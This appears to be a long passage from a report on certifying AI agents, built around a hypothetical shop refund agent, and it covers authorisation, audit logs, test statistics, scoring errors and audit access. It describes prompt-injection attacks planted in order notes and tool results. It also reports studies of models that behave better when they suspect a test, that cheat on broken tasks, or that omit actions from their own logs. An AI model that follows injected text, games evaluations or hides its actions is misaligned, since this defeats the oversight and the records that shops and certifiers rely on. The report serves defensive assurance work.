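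Their proposed test, an assisted evaluation, measures how much help an agent needs to succeed. The agent first works alone, and a standby user then becomes more involved in each round until the agent completes enough of its tasks. For refunds, the first round is a good check of the limit, because with no employee available the agent should leave every refund above 200 euros unpaid. But a success threshold is poor at finding rare violations, because an agent that asks for approval 99 times out of 100 would look like a level 4 agent on most tests.

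### Permission and approval

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) has the most detailed list of requirements. It covers agents that act inside a person's account on a platform, for example by comparing products and buying them. Under the proposal, a platform could not exclude a certified agent merely because it is automated. To be certified, an agent would need to meet requirements in six areas: data use, load on the platform, authorisation, logging, security and accountability.

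Much of this list suits the refund agent, but the main thing missing from it is task performance. Zhang and Xu want certifiers to look beyond whether an agent can complete a task, but their table sets no requirement for doing it correctly. A platform can perhaps leave that to the account holder, but the shop cannot, because it pays for the agent's mistakes.

The certifier would start with what the agent is authorised to do. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that current authentication methods establish who is connecting but not whether the next action is within the agent's mandate. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) reports that agents today typically hold credentials that grant broad powers and could be copied and used elsewhere, and that an attacker can persuade an agent not to use the safeguards protecting them. It proposes narrower mandates that a person signs, with keys held in hardware.

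A machine-readable permission can include the refund limit. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, the owner signs an "identity certificate" that lists what the agent may do, the most it may spend on its own and an expiry date. Despite its name, this certificate is an instruction from the owner. No independent body has verified that the agent or the payment system follows it, which would be the certifier's job.

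The limit also needs careful wording. "No refund above 200 euros without an employee's approval" would allow three payments of 150 euros for the same order. The certifier should count all payments on an order together and check that the payment code enforces the limit, since nothing said in a conversation can change that code.

For larger refunds, the certifier must verify that an employee approved the payment the agent actually made. Zhao illustrates the difficulty with an invented law-firm-style case in which a company says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one for that email. If the server's records are complete, this email contradicts the company's claim.

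Refund approvals should work the same way. The employee approves a particular amount, order and recipient in a system that the agent cannot write to, and the payment code rejects any payment that differs. As Zhao acknowledges, even a perfect record will not show whether the employee understood the request. A certifier could get some evidence of this by mixing obviously wrong requests with real ones and counting how many of the wrong ones employees approve.

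### Attacks, loops and stopping

The refund agent reads text that strangers can write. A customer might put "the manager has approved a full refund" in an order note, or a compromised delivery website might return a false instruction along with a parcel's location. Security specialists call these attacks prompt injection. The certifier should plant such instructions in every source the agent reads, including the results its tools return, because an agent that ignores them in customer messages may still follow them elsewhere.

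No certifier can promise that an agent will resist every attack. Chan and colleagues argue that certificates should contain only claims that someone can feasibly know to be true, and doubt that anyone can establish useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. If certifiers claim more than the science supports, certificates can create a false sense of security. For the refund agent, a defensible claim would combine the agent's results against a defined set of attacks with a limit on how much money a successful attack could cost.

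Protecting data and credentials helps keep that cost low. Zhang and Xu would require an agent to access only the data it needs for its task, keep that data for a limited time, and delete credentials or data when the user withdraws permission. The refund agent needs the order and the return date but not the full card number. Its payment key should work only for refunds to the original payment method, so that a thief would gain little by stealing it. The certifier should also ask the agent for another customer's address to check that it refuses.

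An agent can also do harm by failing to stop. Suppose the payment service pays a refund but its confirmation gets lost. The agent assumes the payment failed and tries again, and the customer receives the money twice. Zhang and Xu include limits on retries and simultaneous requests mainly to protect platforms from overload, but in a shop these limits also protect against losing money. The certifier would simulate lost confirmations and slow connections, and check that the agent pays only once and gives up after a set number of steps.

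Employees also need to be able to stop the agent. According to Zhang and Xu, withdrawing an agent's permission should disable its active credentials and halt pending actions. The difficult cases arise while the agent is acting, so the certifier should press the stop button just after the agent has decided to pay and again just after it has sent the payment. In the second case, the money may already be gone, so the agent's operator needs a list of payments still in progress.

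### Doing the job and asking for help

An agent can stay within its authority and still make ordinary mistakes, such as refunding customers who missed the return deadline or refusing customers who met it. A refund is unauthorised if the agent had no right to make it, perhaps because the order belonged to somebody else or no employee had approved the amount. It makes sense to allow some ordinary mistakes, since the shop's employees make them too, and to set a much stricter limit for unauthorised refunds.

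The certificate should also cover what the agent tells customers. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A refund agent that promises 500 euros in the chat may create a problem for the shop even if the payment code blocks the refund. Blycha and colleagues also point out that technical authorisation does not establish who is legally responsible for an agent's actions, so the certificate should at least name the company answerable for each requirement.

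Some requests need a person whatever the amount, such as when a customer reports an injury, accuses someone of fraud or raises a situation that the policy does not cover. The agent has to recognise these cases, which Feng and colleagues list as an open question for agents that are supposed to seek approval. An agent could pass a test that counts only missed cases by sending everything to an employee, so the certifier also needs a limit on unnecessary handovers. It should also check that an employee answers when the agent hands a customer over.

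### Records that the agent did not write

The specimen certificate for version 4.2 required a complete log but did not specify what the certifier should compare it with. If the agent pays a refund and fails to record it, its log will still look complete.

Zhao proves, under a simple model, that checking the agent's own records cannot fix this if the agent can leave out an action. Digital signatures and chained entries, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, can reveal later tampering but not an event that nobody recorded. In an experiment Zhao cites, a chained log kept by the software running the agent flagged none of 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a log kept outside that software flagged all of them.

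The payment provider already keeps its own records of the refund agent's payments, and the certifier can compare them with the agent's log. Every payment in the provider's records should appear in the log, and every refund in the log should appear in the provider's records. Refusals are harder to verify because they involve no payment, so the certifier would need transcripts from the shop's chat system to check them.

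Zhao also allows a claim to be undecidable, as well as supported or contradicted. If the shop has lost an hour of approval records, the claim that employees approved every large refund is undecidable for that hour. A certifier could not count this as conformity, but it could tell the shop exactly which records were missing.

### The refund agent's requirements

The table below turns these points into requirements for the refund agent. The numbers are invented, and a real certifier would have to justify each one.

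| Requirement | Evidence | Acceptance criterion | Condition of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope:** the agent refunds no more than 200 euros per order without approval | Inspection of the payment code; attempts to exceed the limit, including by splitting payments | The check covers every payment route, and no attempt succeeds in 600 | The agent has no other way to pay |
| **Approval:** an employee approves the amount, order and recipient of each larger refund before payment | Approval records matched with payments; attempts to change details after approval | Every larger payment matches an earlier approval, and no altered payment succeeds in 200 attempts | Employees approve refunds in a system the agent cannot write to |
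| **Hidden instructions:** text that the agent reads cannot extend its authority | Instructions planted in messages, order notes, policy texts and tool results | No planted instruction leads to a payment or disclosure in 1,000 attempts | The agent reads only the sources listed in the annex |
| **Data and credentials:** the agent reveals no other customer's data and never sees the payment key | Requests for other people's data; inspection of key storage | No disclosure in 500 attempts, and the key never reaches the model | The key permits only refunds to the original payment method |
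| **Bounded runs:** the agent stops after 20 tool calls and never pays a claim twice | Simulated timeouts and lost confirmations | No overlong run or duplicate payment in 300 simulated faults | The payment service recognises repeated requests |
| **Interruption:** employees can stop the agent at any point | Stop commands at each stage of a refund | No new payment starts more than 5 seconds after a stop, and the operator gets a list of pending ones | A trained employee can reach the stop control whenever the agent is running |
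| **Task performance:** the agent decides ordinary requests, and explains its decisions, according to the refund policy | 1,000 representative requests, judged by people who know the policy | At most 12 wrong payments, 12 wrong refusals and 12 wrong explanations | English and German only, with the listed version of the policy |
| **Unauthorised refunds:** these occur in fewer than 1 run in 1,000 | Representative runs checked against orders, approvals and payment records | The evidence supports a rate below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence | Fraud screening is switched on, and customers resemble those in the test |
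| **Escalation:** the agent passes cases that need a person to an employee | 200 such cases mixed with 800 routine ones | It hands over at least 195 of the 200 and at most 40 of the 800 | An employee replies within one working day |
| **Records:** another party can reconstruct every refund | The agent's log compared in both directions with the payment provider's records | No unmatched entry | The shop keeps both sets of records for the life of the certificate |

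Version 4.2 would fail this assessment because its 31 wrong refusals exceed the limit of 12. The vendor would have to fix the agent or persuade the certifier to accept a higher limit, which buyers would at least be able to see.

The unauthorised-refund criterion shows why a certificate needs both a rate and a cap. A shop with 5,000 refund conversations a day could meet the criterion and still make almost five unauthorised refunds a day. If the payment code limits each refund to 200 euros, the average loss stays below 1,000 euros a day, which a large shop might accept. Without the cap, a single unauthorised refund could cost more than that. A rate this low is also hard to demonstrate, and the 600 clean attempts behind the specimen certificate would be far too few.

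A few hundred attempts cannot show that something never happens, so testing alone cannot establish that an agent meets a criterion of "none". For the 200-euro limit, most of the confidence comes from reading a short piece of ordinary code, and the attempts are meant to catch any way around the limit that the inspector missed. Resistance to hidden instructions depends on the model, so there is no comparable code to read. A clean result against 1,000 planted instructions is therefore much weaker evidence than the inspector has for the 200-euro limit, even though the two criteria look alike in the table.

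The last column matters as much to the second retailer as the other columns do. If its payment service does not recognise repeated requests, the finding about duplicate payments does not apply to its shop. But a vendor could misuse the column by turning every difficult requirement into a condition, such as "customers do not try to deceive the agent". The certifier should accept a condition only if the shop can control it, or at least detect when it stops being true. The condition that customers resemble those in the test barely meets this standard, since the shop does not choose its customers and can only watch for changes in what they ask.

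### Can anyone certify a general-purpose agent?

The refund agent is an easy case because its purpose is clear. Many agents have no fixed purpose, and the same product may book a flight and later rewrite a company's accounts. An opponent of agent certification could argue that without a fixed purpose there are no requirements to test against, and that any list of tasks will be out of date as soon as a user thinks of a new one.

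The usual reply is to limit the certificate to particular tasks and permissions. Zhang and Xu write that permission to compare products should not include permission to pay for them, and that requirements should become stricter when an action is irreversible or can harm other people. Tuan and Sanyal formalize these limits as an "operational envelope" with five parts: permitted actions, subject area, properties that must always hold, applicable regulations and level of autonomy. A run complies only if every step stays inside the envelope. In their example, an agent that checks financial transactions may report suspicious ones but may not approve a loan.

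This reply works well if software outside the model enforces the limits. The refund agent has a few tools, and the payment system can block anything else. The reply is weaker for an agent that can browse the web and run code, because "may open any page and run any program" permits almost anything. Keeping the agent within its permitted subject area would then depend on the model's own restraint, which is one of the things the certifier is supposed to test.

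Certifying an agent for each task separately may not show that it can safely do them together. An agent might be safe when it only summarises emails or only pays invoices, but one that does both could act on a stranger's emailed instructions to pay an invoice. Ten permissions make 45 possible pairs. A certifier could test the most dangerous combinations and exclude the rest, provided that something stops the agent from using the excluded ones.

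Even a narrow envelope is difficult to test fully. Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare and compared them with 125 regulatory requirements. Scenarios based on a formal description of each industry's concepts and rules covered 48.3 percent of the requirements, leaving more than half untested. A common method that starts from invented types of user covered 33.1 percent.

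The objection therefore rules out a certificate that covers whatever a user might ask for, but a certifier could still certify a general-purpose agent for something more limited. Several rows of the refund table hardly depend on the task, so the certifier could check once that employees can stop the agent, that it never sees its keys, and that another party keeps records of its actions. The certifier could then assess task performance separately for each use, such as booking trips up to a set price. If the owner later gave the agent a new tool, somebody would have to check the agent with that tool before relying on either finding.

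## How much can testing before approval prove?

The refund agent's certificate would require evidence, with 95 percent confidence, that the agent issues unauthorised refunds in fewer than 1 run in 1,000. Conventional software assurance is poorly suited to checking this. *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, by Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, describes existing methods as deterministic. An assessor specifies the right outcome in advance and checks whether the software produces it. But a language model may handle the same message correctly ten times and wrongly the eleventh. The certifier therefore has to estimate how often the agent fails, and the number of test runs determines how low a failure rate the evidence can support.

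### How many clean runs are enough?

Let p be the share of runs in which the agent makes an unauthorised refund. One run is clean with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all n of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The certifier wants an agent exactly at the limit to produce a clean record no more than 5 percent of the time, so it needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

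n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p this is roughly 3/p, so showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. The last column of the table shows how long a shop with 5,000 refund conversations a day would take to reach that number.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Equivalent shop traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | Under 2 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 14 hours |
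| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 6 days |
| 0.0001% | 2,995,731 | About 20 months |

The refund agent needs 2,995 clean runs. At five minutes each, a person would need about 250 hours to judge them. Even if the 600 clean attempts behind the specimen certificate had been ordinary conversations, they would support a bound no tighter than 0.5 percent, which allows up to 25 unauthorised refunds a day in this shop.

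A rule that allows no failures often rejects good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05 percent, half the permitted rate, completes 2,995 runs without a failure only 22 percent of the time. The certifier could instead allow one failure and increase the number of runs to about 4,740, which keeps the risk of false acceptance at 5 percent and raises that agent's chance of passing to 31 percent. But the certifier has to choose its rule before testing starts. If it plans to require 2,995 clean runs but extends the test to 4,740 when it sees one failure, it will accept an agent that fails at exactly the permitted rate about 7.6 percent of the time.

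All these figures assume independent runs drawn at random from real use. Test suites often break the independence assumption by repeating a small number of scenarios. Suppose the certifier writes 300 scenarios and runs each one 10 times. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs carry roughly as much information as 545 independent ones, and a record with no failures supports an upper bound of about 0.55 percent on the failure rate. If the agent always does the same thing in the same scenario, the 3,000 runs carry only as much information as 300 independent ones.

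Random sampling matters even more. Suppose 1 in 200 real customers forges a message from a manager, and the agent accepts it 40 percent of the time. These customers alone would push the rate of unauthorised refunds to 0.2 percent, twice the limit. A random sample of 2,995 real conversations would include about 15 of them, and the agent would almost certainly fail. If the certifier instead invents the conversations and doesn't think to include forged messages, the agent could pass every run. Even a perfect sample from the first retailer would not be a sample of the second retailer's customers.

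### Pass marks and repeated attempts

Many schemes set a pass mark instead of a bound on the failure rate. Tuan and Sanyal propose a "simulation gate" that controls whether an agent can go into production. An agent that passes at least 95 percent of its scenarios can be deployed, one that passes between 80 and 95 percent needs a human operator's approval, and one that passes less than 80 percent can't be deployed. The gate is still a proposed design, and its result depends only on the pass rate. Tuan and Sanyal want agents with more autonomy to face more scenarios and a higher pass mark, but they don't specify the numbers for each level. Each test suite in their pilot had 30 scenarios.

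A pass mark means little without a sample size. If the pass mark is 95 percent, an agent must get at least 19 scenarios right to pass a 20-scenario test. An agent with a true pass rate of 93 percent should fail, but it gets all 20 right with probability 0.93^20, or 23 percent, and exactly 19 right with probability 20 × 0.07 × 0.93^19, or 35 percent, so it passes about 59 percent of the time. If the vendor may try three times, and the attempts are independent, the agent passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.41^3, or about 93 percent.

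| Scenarios | Passes needed | Chance that the 93% agent passes once | Chance of at least one pass in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 59% | 93% |
| 200 | 190 | 17% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 0.6% | 2% |

Even a perfect result on a short test is weak evidence. With 95 percent confidence, 20 correct out of 20 shows only that the true pass rate is above 86 percent, and 30 out of 30 shows that it is above 90 percent. Showing that the pass rate is above 95 percent requires 59 correct out of 59.

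Retakes are a problem mainly when the vendor resubmits an agent that has not really changed. A vendor that has fixed a fault deserves another test, but the certifier should ask what changed and write new scenarios, so that the vendor cannot pass by fixing the agent only for the scenarios it failed. The certifier could also keep the overall risk of false acceptance at 5 percent over three attempts by allotting a third of that risk to each. Each attempt would then need 4,093 runs without an unauthorised refund.

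Vendors can also base a score on the best of several tries without saying so. Princeton's reliability tracker shows a substantial gap for every model between succeeding at least once in several tries and succeeding every time. A customer gets only one try, so a best-of-several score is of very little use to the shop.

A pass rate also gives every failure the same weight. An agent could pass 95 of 100 scenarios and fail all five in which the payment service loses its confirmation. The gate would let it into production, even though it pays twice whenever the confirmation is lost. This is a good reason to give each requirement its own acceptance criterion.

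### Failures too rare to test for

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software on which people's lives depend, such as flight controls. Such software might be required to fail at most once in a billion hours. By the formula above, demonstrating this would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level. Running several separately written versions of the program does not solve the problem, because testing whether the versions fail independently is just as hard.

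Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if an observer knows nothing useful about a program beforehand and sees it run for some period without failing, the program has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. On this reasoning, after 3,000 clean refund conversations, the shop would have roughly a 50 percent chance of handling the next 3,000, less than a day's traffic, without a failure.

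The best-known application to AI concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a company would need them to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

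Testing can easily check whether the refund agent meets its 0.1 percent limit. Checking a limit of one in a million would take 3 million runs, and the vendor would replace the model long before anyone finished them. Agents that can delete a company's records or move large sums may need limits that low.

### What can replace more test runs?

Regulators do approve aircraft, so they must rely on more than clean runs. One possibility is prior evidence. Suppose the certifier thinks that the agent either almost never makes unauthorised refunds or makes them in 0.1 percent of runs. If it considers the two equally likely beforehand, 600 clean runs still leave a 35 percent chance that the agent is the bad kind. If it starts out 90 percent sure that the agent is good, the same runs leave a chance of less than 6 percent. (This also shows why "95 percent confidence" does not mean a 95 percent chance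 that the agent is acceptable.)

The difference between 35 and 6 percent comes entirely from what the certifier believed at the start. Records from version 4.1 might justify some optimism about version 4.2, but less if the vendor has switched language models. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that prior evidence could make up for limited testing when requirements are extreme, because the certifier would already have to be nearly convinced before the test began.

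Formal proof can be much stronger where it applies. Tuan and Sanyal rank methods from simulation, which gives only statistical confidence, up to theorem proving, which covers every possible run. Proof is well suited to the few lines of payment code that compare a refund with 200 euros. It is hard to apply to the language model because model checking, which explores every state a system can reach, requires exact rules for how one state leads to the next. Tuan and Sanyal note that agents built on language models lack such rules. A proof about the payment code also does not cover a second payment route that nobody mentioned to the certifier.

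Architectural limits reduce the losses from rare failures without making the failures less frequent. If the payment system blocks the agent once it has refunded 10,000 euros in a day, the shop knows its maximum daily loss whatever the model does. Engineers can also put two checks in series. If each misses 1 bad refund in 1,000 and they fail independently, only 1 in a million gets past both, and the certifier could test each check separately with a few thousand cases. But if 5 percent of the bad refunds that get past the first check also get past the second, the combined rate is 1 in 20,000. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, so the two checks should at least use different information. For example, one could read the conversation and the other only the order database.

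A vendor can also release the agent in stages, perhaps starting with 1 percent of conversations and a limit of 20 euros. This produces evidence from real customers, which no simulation can fully match. But at 50 conversations a day, reaching 2,995 would take 60 days, and the shop's customers become part of the test. A clean record at 20 euros also may not carry over to 200, because fraudsters can gain ten times as much under the larger limit.

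*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) argues that a few sampled runs miss unsafe actions that have a low but real probability, and proposes replacing random sampling with search. For a fixed model, prompt and environment, its method, BOA, searches the paths the agent could take, down to a chosen level of likelihood, to calculate how probable it is that the agent stays safe. For the refund agent, this could reveal a 1-in-5,000 response to one message without 5,000 repetitions. The certifier would still need a good sample of the messages customers will send, because BOA does not predict them.

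### Gaps, leaks and attackers

A large test can still leave out important situations. Tuan and Sanyal would require a test suite to cover at least 95 percent of the applicable rules before certification, about twice what their own method achieved in the pilot. Covering a rule also does not guarantee that the test will catch a violation. Tuan and Sanyal planted 25 faults in the instructions of test agents. On average, their method's suites contained a suitable scenario for 55 percent of the faults but detected only 40 percent when run. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose auditing test suites by looking for unsafe patterns of tool use that remain after an agent has passed.

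Tests also lose value when they leak. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that exposure to a benchmark can make a model look better at new tasks than it is. This can happen without any cheating by the vendor, because published test conversations can end up in a model's training data. A certifier should keep scenarios secret, replace them, and compare the agent's results on old and new ones, since a large drop on the new ones suggests a leak.

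Attackers adapt, unlike leaks and gaps, which stay the same while the certifier looks for them. The formula for clean runs treats each conversation as a random draw, but a fraudster repeats whatever works and tells other people about it. If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average, someone who tries it 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) says that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

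So even if the system follows none of the 1,000 planted instructions, the result doesn't give a failure rate for next year's attacks. The certifier could instead report how much skilled effort its testers spent before they succeeded or gave up. The second retailer could use that to judge whether an attack is likely to be worth a fraudster's time.

### Faulty tests and faulty scoring

Errors in the scoring can make all these calculations worthless. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examined a benchmark on which leading agents scored 97.5 out of 100 and a simple program with no language model scored 96.8. Part of the reason was that fixed code around the model retried failed requests, removed duplicates and put together the final answer. The scoring was also faulty because it judged correctness by checking the number of submitted lines against the agent's own count,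 and never compared the submitted values with the true ones.

The fixed code matters less to a certifier than to someone comparing models, as long as the certified agent includes the same code. The scoring fault would invalidate the test for either purpose. A test of the refund agent with the same fault would check that the agent had logged five refunds when it reported five, but not whether those customers were entitled to the money.

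Scoring only the final result can also hide a failure. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* that an agent system can return a correct and harmless answer after using resources it had no permission to access. For example, the refund agent might pay the right customer the right amount after opening three other customers' orders.

If a language model judges the conversations and misses 20 percent of unauthorised refunds, the certifier needs 3,744 runs with no flags to support the 0.1 percent limit, instead of 2,995. To make this correction, the certifier has to measure the miss rate, for example by mixing known unauthorised refunds into the conversations being judged. A judge that wrongly flags 1 good run in 1,000 will also produce about three false alarms in a test of this size, so a person has to check every flag before the certifier rejects an applicant.

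The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect the result. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, argue that a trustworthy judge should reach the same verdict if somebody rewords the safety policy without changing its meaning. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models using 12 versions of a judge's prompt. The safest and least safe models kept their places, while some in the middle changed order. This is a problem for certification, because a pass mark matters most for agents close to it.

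*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a test before using it. Its framework is for tasks in which something changes while the agent is working. In one experiment, a clinic changed an appointment's location after the agent had read it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks with no further information, in 2 with a reminder to check, and in 15 when the page showed the new location. A shop's return policy could also change during a conversation, and a test with a fixed policy would not show how the agent handles the change.

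Before any agent takes an EnvOS test, the framework's software checks that the change happens at the right moment and affects nothing else. A scripted solution must show that the task is still possible, and deliberately limited scripts help confirm that the test can expose the intended weakness. The scoring program must also distinguish correct records from corrupted ones. Each check ends in a pass, a violation or, if the software could not assess it, a "monitor error", which does not count as a pass.

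The solvability check addresses a real problem. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cyber test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model persistently tried to cheat, which was worth knowing, but the institute could learn nothing from the failed task about the skill it had meant to measure.

After each run, EnvOS first checks whether the run was valid and only then whether the agent succeeded. If a certifier tries to switch off fraud screening but it stays on, the run provides no evidence about outages, however well the agent behaved. The certifier must set the rules for validity beforehand, or a vendor could call every failure invalid. Kadu and colleagues also tested their scoring on deliberately corrupted records. It rejected all 26 in one set but only 25 of 39 in another, which outsiders had generated. Simple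 log checks caught 4 of those 39, so the framework is a large improvement, but a certifier should not assume that its records are sound merely because they passed.

Runs without a usable result need the same caution. Suppose 40 of the refund agent's 2,995 runs crash and leave no record. Dropping them barely changes the calculation, but the agent may have crashed because it was stuck repeating payments. If all 40 involved unauthorised refunds, the failure rate would be 1.3 percent, 13 times the limit. Wang and colleagues audited agent-safety benchmarks, including InjecAgent, which tests whether agents follow instructions hidden in tool results. They found that the share of usable outputs on InjecAgent ranged from 38.7 to 100 percent, depending on the model.

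### Are agent-safety scores stable?

Wang and colleagues give little reason to think that published safety scores measure a stable property of a model. If they did, a certifier could save a lot of work by reusing them. In an early comparison of seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising harmless records, with a rank correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from the larger set had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, so the original pattern could easily have been chance.

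The audit ran each model only once per benchmark, so it cannot show how much scores vary between runs. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) provides some evidence on this, using a severity scale from 1 to 10. With ten runs, the remaining variation from rerunning was below 0.1 points, far smaller than the difference of about 1 point between models with and without their safety training. This stability means little for many kinds of behavior, because they almost never appear and so get nearly the same score every time.

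Other comparisons suggest that a model's ranking depends heavily on the choice of test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found almost no agreement in how four benchmarks ranked models. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared 13 language models under different benchmarks and scoring methods, and again the models in the middle of the ranking were the ones that changed position. A review cited in *EvalSafetyGap* found that only 16 percent of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

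The software around the model can also change its behavior. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that building a scientific agent around a model could make it more or less likely to comply with harmful requests, without any change to the model. It recommends testing the complete agent and retesting it whenever the model, instructions, tools or control software change. For the refund agent, a published score for the language model could help the certifier decide what to test first, but it could not replace any of the 2,995 runs.

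### When the model suspects a test

The calculations above all assume that the agent behaves in a test as it would with a real customer. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, puts this assumption in doubt. It may also become harder to detect. Monitors typically read the text in which a model plans its actions, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports signs from pre-deployment testing that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

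A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. Anthropic tried to measure the connection in its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its own models, by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of the transcripts, the evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The paper also points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

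A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34 percent of runs of a task, but in only 7 percent when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark. The figures for the previous version, Fable 5.1, were 57 and 53 percent. The work took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

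Clean test runs can mislead a certifier if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the refund agent recognises 96 percent of test conversations as tests and never makes an unauthorised refund in those, but makes one in 5 percent of the conversations it takes to be real. Each test run then fails with probability 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.2 percent, and the agent has about a 55 percent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If it does, the certifier would conclude that the failure rate is below 1 percent, when the rate with real customers could be close to 5 percent. More runs of the same kind would eventually expose this agent, but they would not expose one that recognised every test.

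The certifier can make its tests more realistic by basing them on real conversations, and it can check whether results differ when the model appears to suspect a test. Neither step guarantees that the model has not noticed it is being tested. This problem does not affect the 200-euro limit, because the payment code blocks larger refunds whatever the model believes. But the model judges who is entitled to a refund, so the certificate should state that it is valid only if the agent behaves with customers as it did in the tests. Somebody then has to check this by comparing the test results with records from the live shop.

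## How would the audit be carried out, and with what access?

An auditor who can only chat with the refund agent can count its wrong payments but can't tell whether the payment code enforces the 200-euro limit, whether employees read the refunds they approve, or whether the vendor withheld its worst test results. What an audit can establish depends on the access the vendor gives the auditor, as well as on the number of test runs.

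### The steps of an audit

The certifier and the vendor first agree on the scope: which version the audit covers, which requirements apply, what result meets each one, and what the auditor may examine. Brundage and colleagues wrote their advice for audits of leading AI developers, but most of it applies to smaller ones too. They recommend recording the questions, measures and criteria before anyone sees results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. The auditor still needs some freedom to widen the scope. If the agent can also issue gift vouchers, for example, an audit that covers only card refunds would miss an easy way around the limit.

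The vendor then freezes the version. The auditor records the exact language model and takes a digital fingerprint of the instructions, tool descriptions and payment code. This fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the files. If the vendor rents the model from another company, it has to use a fixed release, because otherwise that company could update the model during the audit.

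Next, the auditor collects documents, such as the refund policy, past test results, incident reports and records of who approved each release. Interviews help show whether people work as the documents describe. The auditor could ask an employee to explain the last ten large refunds they approved, and ask an engineer what it would take to raise the 200-euro limit. If any engineer could raise the limit alone without anyone noticing, the policy documents would probably not mention that.

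The auditor also reruns some of the vendor's own tests to check that the vendor reported the results honestly. The auditor has to choose these tests at random, since a vendor that picks the sample can leave out false results. If 10 of the vendor's 500 reported results are false, a random sample of 50 has about a 65 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has about a 97 percent chance. A rerun can differ from the original by chance, so the auditor should repeat any test that disagrees before accusing the vendor of misreporting.

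The auditor's own tests come next, including the 2,995 representative runs and the planted instructions. Brundage and colleagues want companies to agree not to view, keep or train on these tests without the auditor's consent. The auditor can also hide a unique string of text, known as a canary, in the tests. If a later model can reproduce the string, its developer has probably trained it on them.

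The auditor then checks that the tested agent is the one serving customers. Matching fingerprints show that the files are the same. The vendor has no file for a rented model, so the auditor can instead ask both systems the same questions many times and compare how often they give each answer. If the tested agent answers yes to a borderline question 70 percent of the time and the live agent 50 percent, asking each about 120 times gives a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

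The auditor records each unmet requirement as a nonconformity, with the evidence for it. Version 4.2's 31 wrong refusals would be one, since the limit is 12. The vendor can correct factual errors, perhaps by showing that four of the 31 customers had already received their money, which would still leave 27. It can also fix the agent, but this creates version 4.3, and the auditor has to repeat every test that the change could affect. Repeating only the refusal test would be a mistake, because making the agent more generous would reduce wrong refusals but could increase wrong payments. Brundage and colleagues would keep the company's objections and the auditor's answers on record, and send unresolved disputes to arbitration.

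Finally, the certifier decides and reports. The report should state the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning. It should also explain why anything was excluded, because running out of time is very different from being refused access. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should hold the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

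### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to a system and sees the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect everything inside the system, including its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its internal activity as it produces an answer. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as a view of some internal activity without the full weights. Even an auditor with black-box access learns more by testing a version without safeguards, because this shows what could happen if the safeguards failed.

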